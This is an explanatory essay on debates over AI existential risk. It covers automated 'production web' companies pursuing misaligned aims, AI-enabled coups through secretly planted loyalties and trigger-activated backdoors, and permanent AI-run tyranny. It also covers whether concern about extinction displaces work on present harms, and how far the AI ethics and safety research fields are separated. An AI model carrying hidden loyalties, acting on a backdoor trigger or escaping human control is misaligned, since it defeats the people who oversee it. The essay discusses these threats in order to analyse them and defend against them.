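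Much of the story depends on people continuing to hand over control after they stop understanding what the companies do. Shareholders, insurers and governments might object well before the air became hard to breathe. The companies' aims also differ from what people want, so the story is partly about misaligned AI, not just a lack of responsibility. If every company's systems did what its owners wanted, the owners could tell them to preserve the atmosphere, although each owner would still want the others to pay for it.

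Christiano was confident that people could use aligned AI through existing firms and governments. Critch replied that giving everyone more powerful assistants "does not automatically make society overall healthier", and might only speed up a destructive process. He wanted AI systems to fit into society as well as serve their users, for example by being transparent. He said the largest part of the existential risk he foresaw came from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. This is his judgement, and neither the production web nor the flash crash can show that he is right.

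Dependence would make the harm hard to reverse. Critch and Russell compare people who rely on automated companies to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else and must then protect the trees. They also point to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now struggle to restrain. In their best ending, people still manage to shut the companies down but suffer decades of hardship. That would be a catastrophe, though not an existential one.

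The production web also requires a complete chain of companies that can operate without people, and nobody has built one. If highly automated companies still needed human suppliers, repairers and customers, people would still have a way to stop them. The story would also be less plausible if regulators could make such companies keep records that people understand without making the companies uncompetitive. Critch and Russell take some encouragement from food regulation. Shoppers can't taste a little lead in a meal, but regulators can test for it and make shops keep records.

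### Seizing power with AI

People who want to seize power illegally usually need many others to cooperate. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Protesters resisted, many soldiers were slow to carry out orders, and within about three hours lawmakers had got inside and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later partly credited the passive behaviour of soldiers and police for this outcome.

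Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. They identified three dangers:

- A head of state or company could replace officials, soldiers or employees with AI systems loyal only to that person.
- Someone could secretly build loyalty to themselves into AI systems that other people then trusted and used.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, designing weapons or planning a takeover.

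Secret loyalties are worrying because a developer could make them appear only under particular conditions. Researchers have already trained a language model that behaved badly only when given a trigger phrase, as in one of the insecure-code experiments. If most of a country's armed forces used systems derived from one company's model, a single hidden instruction could affect all those systems.

Sole access would become more likely if AI greatly sped up AI research, because one company might then get far ahead of the others. Restricting a dangerous model to a few vetted users for safety keeps it away from criminals, but it also gives those users an advantage over everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want several independent parties to have access to powerful capabilities. They also want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and auditors to check them for secret loyalties.

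Their argument is about systems more capable and reliable than current ones. Today's models can help a hacker, but they can't replace an army or run a government. A would-be dictator would also need AI that reliably obeyed, which is hard to build for the same reasons that alignment is hard. Rivals at home and abroad might have similar AI. These obstacles make a coup less likely, but progress in alignment would remove one of them, because an aligned system can reliably obey a tyrant.

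Surveillance of political opponents is an early form of this danger. Kasirzadeh mentions phone hacking aimed at opposition politicians in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against activists in Poland. Surveillance had not yet made Poland's government impossible to remove, since the governing party lost the 2023 election and the next parliament investigated the spyware.

### When a tyranny would count as existential

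A tyranny that most people survived would be existential only in the wider sense, and only if it were permanent. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think a repressive surveillance state would qualify if it became stable. The regime would also have to control all or nearly all of the world, because free countries could preserve humanity's prospects and might eventually help bring it down.

A regime can last a long time without being permanent. If it has a constant yearly probability *r* of falling, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)^*n*.

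| Yearly chance of falling (invented figures) | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a tyrannical regime's yearly chance of collapse fell from 5% to 0.1%, several generations would be condemned to live under it, but humanity would very probably get another chance within 10,000 years. A regime would have to be far more stable than any known government to permanently end humanity's prospects.

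AI might make such stability possible. Dictatorships have often fallen or changed course because of revolts, coups, defeat in war or the death of a ruler. Automated police could stop revolts, loyal AI officials would not plot coups, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AI could also solve the problem of succession. A regime could store an exact record of its founders' aims, keep many copies to prevent errors, and have AI systems apply those aims for millions of years.

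A permanent tyranny would require its AI systems to keep the same aims through every repair, replacement and unforeseen event, with nobody able to exploit a flaw. If developers found that AI systems' aims drifted over long periods despite their best efforts, the argument that a tyranny could become permanent would be weaker, although the drifting systems could be dangerous themselves. Evidence about the risk of coups should be available sooner. Testers could secretly plant loyalties in models and see whether independent auditors find them. Armed forces could also buy AI from competing suppliers and test whether it refuses illegal orders. Good results would suggest that a coup is less likely, provided that the head of state could not order the military to remove the safeguards.

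## Whether concern about extinction displaces concern about present harms

An hour spent trying to prevent a permanent tyranny can't also be spent helping someone rejected by a biased hiring tool. Some critics go further and argue that concern about extinction takes attention and resources away from harms AI is already causing. This distraction argument combines four claims: that talk of extinction occupies the public's attention, absorbs research money, takes up lawmakers' time, and helps AI companies avoid scrutiny of what they do now.

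Experiments count against the claim that warnings about extinction draw public attention away from present harms, though they tested only individual readers. Donors worried about catastrophe spend heavily, but there is little sign that they diverted this money from AI ethics. Politics and lobbying explain the recent retreats from rules on bias better than fear of extinction does. Companies may benefit from warnings about extinction, but that doesn't show that they orchestrated them.

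### Who makes the argument

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Within days, Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" and listed harms that they said the letter did not address, including the exploitation of workers, data theft, the spread of AI-made media and the concentration of power.

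They were not quite fair to the letter, since they praised its proposal for watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic. They make a better point about responsibility, which is that people who imagine a "powerful digital mind" acting on its own may forget that a company built the software and should answer for it.

In a later, harsher critique summarised by DAIR, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace much of the drive to build human-level AI to ideas rooted in eugenics, and argue that the movement uses the language of safety to evade accountability. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) adds that the traditional aim of AI safety was a utopia of "posthuman" beings spread across the universe. Even if this claim about the field's origins is right, it doesn't show that a warning about engineered pathogens is false, or that the warning leaves a rejected job applicant worse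 off.

In 2023, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, argued that prioritizing hypothetical existential harms shifts resources and legislative attention away from present harms. Richards and colleagues argued in Noema that attention is finite and people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a focus on extinction might lead regulators and researchers to neglect mass surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI.

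Others who want a change of focus take the long-term risks seriously. In an interview, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick says people should obviously worry about an apocalypse. But he fears they won't be able to talk about anything else, including how AI affects jobs and schools. He wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) likewise accept that long-term risks matter but want the debate to centre on accountability. They wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems.

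Mollick's version is easier to test than DAIR's, because it is true only if present harms get less attention than they otherwise would. Someone who considers extinction by AI a fantasy will regard any time spent on it as wasted, whether or not it takes attention from anything else.

### What headlines about extinction do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants were American in two experiments and half American, half British in the other. They read five news headlines, each with a short introduction. ChatGPT had rewritten all the text in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would read about different things in the same style.

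One group read headlines about existential risks, another about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

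| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Change in the first or second experiment | Change in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (*P* < 0.01) | +0.12 (*P* = 0.22) |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (*P* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*P* = 0.71) |
| They would have a large impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (*P* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*P* = 0.67) |

Here *P* is roughly the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

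Only the drop of 0.42 points fits the distraction argument. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with a larger sample. Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

Still, the experiments can't fully support the article's title. Asking people about bias reminds them of it, so a survey can't detect whether they had stopped thinking about it. Respondents can also give every harm a high rating, so their ratings don't show how stories about those harms compete for limited space on a newspaper's front page. The control group saw no headlines, so comparing it with the extinction group doesn't show what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about bias.

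The experiments also took place between February and June 2024, well before the warnings of 2026, and measured the effect of reading a few headlines once rather than the effect of years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments are evidence against the claim that concern about extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but leave open how it affects funding, expertise and institutional priorities.

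*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites search data covering a longer period, which suggest that Google searches related to AI ethics held steady or grew after extinction became a popular subject in 2023. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that DAIR criticized, but anyone can check the search data.

Growth in coverage of present harms doesn't settle whether concern about extinction displaces it, either. Suppose a newspaper runs 10 stories a month about AI, six on present harms and one on extinction. A year later it runs 20, nine on present harms and eight on extinction. Coverage of present harms has grown by half, but its share has fallen from 60% to 45%. The extinction stories displaced stories about present harms only if the newspaper would otherwise have run more than nine of them, and nobody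 can observe how many it would have run.

### Where the money comes from

The best figures on AI safety funding are in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which uses "AI safety" mostly for work on catastrophic and existential risks. Its estimates for individual donors add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor, with $409 million in 2025 and about $1 billion planned for 2026. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* quotes a 2017 estimate that put all spending on AI safety at about $9 million.

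These totals are rough. Many of the figures are guesses based on public information, some grants appear twice because one fund gives to another, and Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general.

No comparable count exists for AI ethics. In 2025 ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years for AI that serves people, or about $100 million a year, but the money covers education and the arts as well as research on harms. Universities, governments and companies also pay for much work on fairness and privacy, often without labelling it AI ethics. Donors who focus on catastrophe probably give much more than those who focus on present harms, but nobody can reliably say how much more funding that field receives overall.

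Diversion would require donors to have moved money from one field to the other, so a large funding gap is not evidence of it. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big donors have supported AI safety for a long time and little money has come from donors new to the field. Coefficient funds about a dozen causes, and if it had never taken up AI, its money would more likely have gone to the others, such as global health, than to studies of biased algorithms.

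Some grants for work on present harms grew after interest in extinction risk surged. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. It also gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. Two organisations are a small sample, and the foundation may have planned these grants before the surge.

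The two kinds of funding may also overlap. Critch sits on the board of the organisation that runs grant rounds for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly funds work to reduce existential risk from AI. The fund's 2026 round included a "Fairness Track" with about $8 million in recommended grants, although the name alone doesn't show that the recipients study discrimination.

Funding for research on catastrophic risk could still displace work on present harms by attracting researchers. A graduate student who would otherwise have studied fairness may choose catastrophic risk because more grants are available for it. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how many researchers have switched for that reason.

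### What governments enacted, delayed and dropped

If fear of extinction were pushing present harms off the political agenda, we would expect rules on catastrophic risk to advance while rules on bias and privacy retreat. Since 2024, that pattern has appeared in some places but not others.

| Place | Present harms | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AISI dropped bias from its remit in 2025 | AISI kept testing for them |
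| United States (federal) | President Trump revoked protections in 2025, but Congress banned intimate deepfakes | Trump revoked a duty to report safety tests, but kept some government testing |
| European Union | High-risk duties moved to 2027 and 2028 | Powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026 |
| California | Deepfake laws in 2024, a ban on AI-only firing decisions in 2026 | A veto in 2024, a narrower law in 2025 |

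The best example in support of the distraction argument is Britain's AI Safety Institute. The government launched it in November 2023 with a promise to examine everything from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An institute has limited staff, so choosing one subject can mean giving up another.

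But the new remit emphasised crime and national security, including cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present harms. A House of Lords committee had asked for something similar a year earlier. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and shouldn't distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation.

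The timing also suggests a diplomatic motive. Three days before the change, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and Britain wanted good relations with his government. Concern about extinction may still have played an indirect part, because an institute that had concentrated on extreme risks from the start could drop bias with little effect on its main work.

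The Trump administration officials who cut protections against AI bias were not worried about extinction. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had told agencies to deal with discrimination, fraud and job losses and had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Trump's AI plan that July called for removing references to misinformation and diversity from federal guidance on AI risk. It also asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test models for threats to national security. Trump opposed diversity programmes well beyond AI, which explains the cuts to bias protections better than any concern about human survival.

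Congress acted on one present harm in 2025 by making it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including images made with AI. The same year, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws. The block would have threatened state rules on both hiring tools and catastrophic risk, so people concerned about present harms and people concerned about extinction both had reason to oppose it.

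The European Union's handling of its AI Act looks at first like a clear example of displacement. The Act puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or public benefits. Most of these duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission still gained the power in August 2026, as planned, to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including some rules that concern catastrophic risk.

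The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. Businesses also lobbied hard, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They got much of what they wanted on high-risk systems but not on general-purpose models, and nothing suggests that fear of extinction caused the different outcomes. The rules on general-purpose models also help with present harms, because they require developers to publish a summary of their training data. DAIR had asked for disclosure of this kind in 2023.

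California has enacted some bills on each kind of harm and vetoed others. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. In 2025 he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk and vetoed a bill to restrict automated decisions about workers. In 2026 the state banned employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone. The ban is the sort of jobs policy that Mollick feared nobody would discuss, and it came in a year when warnings of extinction were in the news for months.

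Swoboda and colleagues concluded from evidence up to 2024 that politicians were still addressing present harms. The retreats of 2025 and 2026 make that conclusion too optimistic, but they don't show that concern about extinction caused politicians to retreat.

### Whether the warnings protect companies

Critics argue that warnings of extinction might benefit AI companies by advertising their products as immensely powerful, drawing attention away from the products' present faults, or persuading governments to impose rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In October, the blogger Scott Alexander rejected all three arguments in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He is not a neutral party, since Manifund lists him among those who recommend grants for AI safety.

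Alexander points out that many people with no stake in the companies share the fear. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Some employees gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Alexander adds that company leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology.

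Alexander's evidence is good evidence that the warnings are sincere and not part of a plot. It doesn't rebut Mollick's complaint, because Mollick doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and sincere warnings can still distract people. Amodei's history also supports another criticism, that concern about superintelligence contributed to the industry whose present harms the critics want to stop. People who feared superintelligence helped to found OpenAI and Anthropic.

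The companies' lobbying is a better test of their priorities than their leaders' beliefs. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next month, *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. A company that publicly warns of extinction while privately lobbying against rules for its existing systems is behaving much as the critics describe.

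But companies have also resisted rules on the distant dangers. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the catastrophic-risk bill that Newsom vetoed. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group whose first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law on catastrophic risk. This opposition makes it less likely that the warnings were meant to bring about convenient regulation. The laws that have passed, such as the one in Illinois, also put most of the burden on the largest companies.

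Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening politicians is a risky way to avoid regulation. They also doubt that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, because the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They are less convincing when they cite Google's apology for inaccurate images from its Gemini model to show that companies care about immediate harms, because an apology after public embarrassment is weak evidence of what a company asks lawmakers to do.

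Donors' conflicts of interest deserve suspicion too. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, and researchers who depend on that money may hesitate to criticise the company. Coefficient has tried to avoid this problem by giving the shares from its investments in for-profit AI companies to a malaria charity by default, so that its policy grants don't depend on those companies' success.

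### The reverse charge

Some people who worry about extinction think that concern about present harms displaces concern about extinction. A forum post, *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, collects their arguments that present harms are already covered by laws while few laws cover extinction-level threats, and that preparing for extinction would take more work and might be more urgent. The argument about laws was stronger before California, New York and Illinois passed laws on such threats.

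*Big bang, low bar* criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday because AI poses risks today. Its title refers to a basic principle of risk management, that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people should prepare for it. For example, an airline would ground a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, but not one with a 1% chance of losing a suitcase. The principle is a good reason not to dismiss extinction merely because it is unlikely, but it doesn't show that work on present harms prevents people from preparing for it.

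There is also little evidence that concern about present harms displaces concern about extinction. The closest example is Newsom's 2024 veto of a bill that covered only the largest AI models. He objected that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as dangerous, but he also said it could burden California's AI companies and hold back innovation. The industry's opposition explains the veto at least as well as concern about present harms does.

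## How far apart the research communities are, and proposals to join them

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety could help each other if neither concern clearly crowds out the other, but their published papers suggest that they seldom do. Two large studies found that most research stays within one field. The gap is probably smaller than the headline figures suggest, and neither study shows that it does much harm.

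It looks easier for the two fields to agree on particular rules than to merge. For example, a law on reporting AI incidents could serve both if they can agree on which incidents count.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined researchers in the same community, a measure known as homophily.

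Roytburg and Miller's separate figures for each community imply that out of every 1,000 co-authorship links, about 469 joined two safety researchers, 362 joined two ethics researchers, and 169 crossed between the communities. If the researchers had ignored the division when choosing co-authors, only about half of the links would have stayed within one community. Researchers therefore strongly preferred co-authors from their own community, at least as Roytburg and Miller defined the communities.

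The study classified papers by keyword, using 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords counted as pure ethics, and the other 9.5% counted as mixed. The safety keywords included "explainability", "jailbreaking" and "human feedback", while the ethics keywords included "transparency", "misinformation" and "copyright". A paper on explaining loan decisions could therefore count as pure safety if it used the word "explainability" and none of the ethics keywords. The safety group also includes a lot of work on the faults of current chatbots, so the study can't show how isolated extinction-risk researchers are.

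A language model then removed irrelevant papers. Two people checked 120 of its decisions. One agreed with 109 and the other with 113. Their agreement supports the model's selection of papers, but it doesn't test whether the keywords assigned those papers to the correct side.

The treatment of authors is a bigger problem. Roytburg and Miller left out the 78% of authors who had only one paper in the sample, because their links were too sparse to analyse. Of the 4,564 who remained, 51% had a mixed record. Yet the published percentages fit together exactly only if every author is on one side or the other. They apparently either dropped the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side, and either choice would hide many of the people who connect the communities. This makes it hard to accept their statement that over four in five collaborations join people who work exclusively on one subject.

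Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but their detailed results are about authors. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of collaboration between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, and very little comes from the divide between the fields.

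The distances between researchers also make the divide look less dramatic. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were random. Such chains connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be within five links of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

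### How often each field discusses the other

Researchers can read and respond to each other's work without writing papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for this kind of exchange in 3,555 papers published up to July 2025, about half from each field. The ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so the safety papers came from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They included preprints that had not been peer reviewed.

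A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement measured how seriously the paper discussed the other field's positions, and integration measured how far it combined the two fields' concerns or methods. Splitting each score into high (3 or 4) and low (1 or 2) produced four groups.

| Group | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
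|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Of the 3,536 papers with full text available, 95.4% fell into the disengagement category. Coexistence papers also score low on engagement, so more than 97% of papers did not seriously discuss the other field's positions. Still, 25% of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers at least mentioned the other field.

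Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, for example by arguing that real systems often lack the abilities that fears of losing control are based on. Safety papers were more likely to combine the two fields' concerns. These differences are statistically significant but rest on small numbers, with only 26 confrontational ethics papers and 6 confrontational safety papers.

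The scores are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where the reasons persuaded them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The first pair of figures is the better test because they had not yet seen the model's reasons.

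The check covered only 100 of the papers that the model had classed as disengaged. If the model misplaced even 5% of the papers in that group, it missed about 170 that belong in the other three groups, more than it found in those groups combined. Over 90% of papers would still be disengaged, so the main finding is fairly safe, but the comparisons between the small groups are much less reliable.

### Whether the separation matters

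Neither study compares AI ethics and AI safety with other neighbouring fields, so it is hard to know whether their separation is unusual. Cardiologists and dentists, for example, rarely write papers together, and few people see this as a serious problem.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but their scores don't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on making image recognition work in fog would count as disengaged even though it had no reason to mention AI ethics. Much of the separation comes from the fields studying different subjects. Only the ethics papers gave significant attention to facial recognition or people's inability to appeal automated decisions. Backdoor attacks, collusion between AI agents, and agents that tamper with their own reward signals appeared almost entirely in the safety papers.

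The communities are separate but rarely hostile in their papers. The 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training started a public quarrel between what Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas call "two overlapping communities", but only 32 of the 3,536 papers (0.9%) were confrontational. The quarrel may be worse on social media and in online forums, which neither study covered.

Separation is more likely to waste effort when both fields study the same thing. For instance, researchers in both have found that popular tests often don't measure what they are supposed to, and each group could have used the other's examples. An ethics paper argued that many benchmarks never define what they measure, and a safety paper found that tools meant to detect whether a model believes a sentence may only detect whether the sentence contains a negation.

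The divide probably does the most harm when one field's remedy interferes with the other's. Filters against toxic language can suppress minority dialects, and one of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed proved that a system is harder to train when it must both resist attacks and protect privacy than when it must do only one. A developer who needs both properties can't rely on two groups that each study one. Yet the 59 bridging papers are mostly about values and governance, and none dealt with resistance to attacks, compared with about 20% of the disengaged papers.

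### Proposals for working together

The proposals for closing the gap differ mainly in how much people would have to give up. A hypothetical bill requiring AI developers to report serious incidents to a regulator within 72 hours can illustrate the differences. Of the proposals below, only Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's mentions incident reporting, so the applications of the others to this bill are inferences.

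In 2018, Baum proposed that presentists and futurists stop arguing about timing and recognise a more important division, between researchers who develop AI out of intellectual interest and those who want it to benefit society. The second group would promote norms, technical research and policies that improve all kinds of AI. Baum thought they should often emphasise near-term AI, because researchers and policymakers care more about it. They might therefore campaign for the reporting law by talking about OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare website, and expect the same law to produce early warnings about more dangerous systems. Futurists would have to adjust more than presentists, because they would be putting the other group's examples ahead of their own.

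In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a more modest proposal, that the two groups support the same policies without agreeing on the reasons. They called this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. For example, a civil rights group could support the reporting law to expose discrimination, and a group worried about extinction could support it to expose agents that escape control. Stix and Maas summarised the idea for an ethics audience in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021).

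The groups could keep their reasons for supporting a law to themselves, but they would still have to agree on its text, and drafting it would reveal their different priorities. Illinois's definition of a critical safety incident would leave out a biased hiring tool, so a civil rights group would gain little from copying it. A broader definition might bring that group in, but it would also give companies more reason to oppose the law and regulators more reports to read.

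Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher suggested in 2023 that both sides use ordinary risk management. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year while planning for changes that could end its business in 20 years, and its managers don't usually treat these as rival causes. They estimate how likely each problem is and how bad it would be, then decide whether to tolerate the risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity. The reporting law might then require immediate reports of rare and dangerous events and quarterly totals for common, smaller harms.

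The difficulty is in the estimates. Suppose biased systems cause 200 incidents a year that cost $1 million each, and there is a 1% chance each year that an escaped agent does $50 billion of damage. The expected yearly losses are $200 million from bias and $500 million from the agent. If the chance is instead put at 0.1%, the expected loss from the agent falls to $50 million and the priorities reverse. The method is useful for showing exactly where people disagree, but it can't supply the missing probability. Sætra and Danaher also admit that some critics consider putting any numbers on such risks a political act, and are unlikely to work with others on a risk matrix.

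Gideon Futerman's proposal, also from 2023, is the most ambitious. He argued that present and future harms both come from a few companies that can make decisions affecting everyone without answering to anyone. He therefore proposed that the two communities form a broad political coalition to curb the companies' power and to slow or stop research on more advanced AI. He pointed out that fairly small coalitions had held back solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Such a coalition would see a reporting law as a modest first step and would probably demand that the reports be public.

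Futerman's proposed coalition requires people to agree that the AI companies' power is the main problem. One commenter replied that if AI is nowhere near superintelligence, its harms may be small enough for the benefits to outweigh them, so the disagreement about how dangerous it is can't be set aside. Futerman answered that he was addressing people who already think the risks are too high. That narrows his coalition considerably. Anthropic's safety researchers, for example, would also be hard to include, because they work for one of the companies he wants to restrain.

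Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask only that researchers work together on problems both fields share. They leave aside whether the communities or their philosophies can be reconciled. The problems they list include weaknesses in tests, conflicts between safeguards, the control of open models, the combined behaviour of many AI systems, and public oversight of companies racing each other. Only six papers dealt with the combined behaviour of many systems in a way that engaged both fields.

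Joint research could settle what an incident report should contain. Safety researchers would want to know what the system did and how many times it had run without trouble, while ethics researchers would want to know who was harmed and whether those people could appeal. Ethics researchers who try to bridge the two fields have so far shown little interest in this area. Public oversight came up in only 1 of the 21 bridging papers from AI ethics, compared with 13 of the 38 from AI safety and 7 of the 26 ethics papers that attacked the safety field.

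Roytburg and Miller also propose changing institutions, through conference tracks with reviewers from both fields and benchmarks that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaks and treats groups fairly. They want each field to borrow the other's methods, as Karvonen and Marks did when they used interpretability tools to remove racial bias from hiring decisions. That experiment is a better argument for cooperation than most general appeals because it fixed a specific problem.

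For the reporting law, Stix and Maas's approach looks the most practical, because legislators can vote for the same text for different reasons. Joint research would help improve the text, but campaigners needn't wait for the two fields to reconcile.

### The case for staying separate

Some people think a close alliance would be a mistake. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, fears that a popular movement would abandon the issue of extinction risk in favour of causes that draw bigger crowds, such as stopping data centres. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that he considers expert credibility one of the safety community's main assets and thinks a badly run movement could destroy it. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes his prediction that such a movement would "muddy the policy conversation" with unworkable proposals. According to the article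 itself, there is little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, people protesting against a local data centre and researchers who write about the singularity.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to reach the general public. It parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words.

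Many critics in AI ethics don't want the alliance either. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", has said that people who warn of extinction are not natural allies of those who work on present harms. If she is right that the warnings are a distraction, helping to spread them would set back her cause.

Some distance between the communities also has scientific value. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that separate communities can pursue independent lines of research that a forced synthesis would dilute. If everyone used the same tests and went to the same conferences, they would be more likely to make the same mistakes. One of Futerman's commenters warned that allies may also hold back awkward opinions to keep the peace. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that confrontation is sometimes better than cooperation.

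These arguments are much stronger against a merger than against cooperation on a single law. An organisation can support incident reporting alongside allies whose research it criticises. Leicht's worry about extinction being crowded out also depends on it having a secure place in the debate now. Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which every demographic group ranked extinction last among their concerns about AI. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever organises will shape the result. If he is right, a safety community that stays out of politics to protect its message may fail to get anyone to act on it.

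### Who belongs in a coalition

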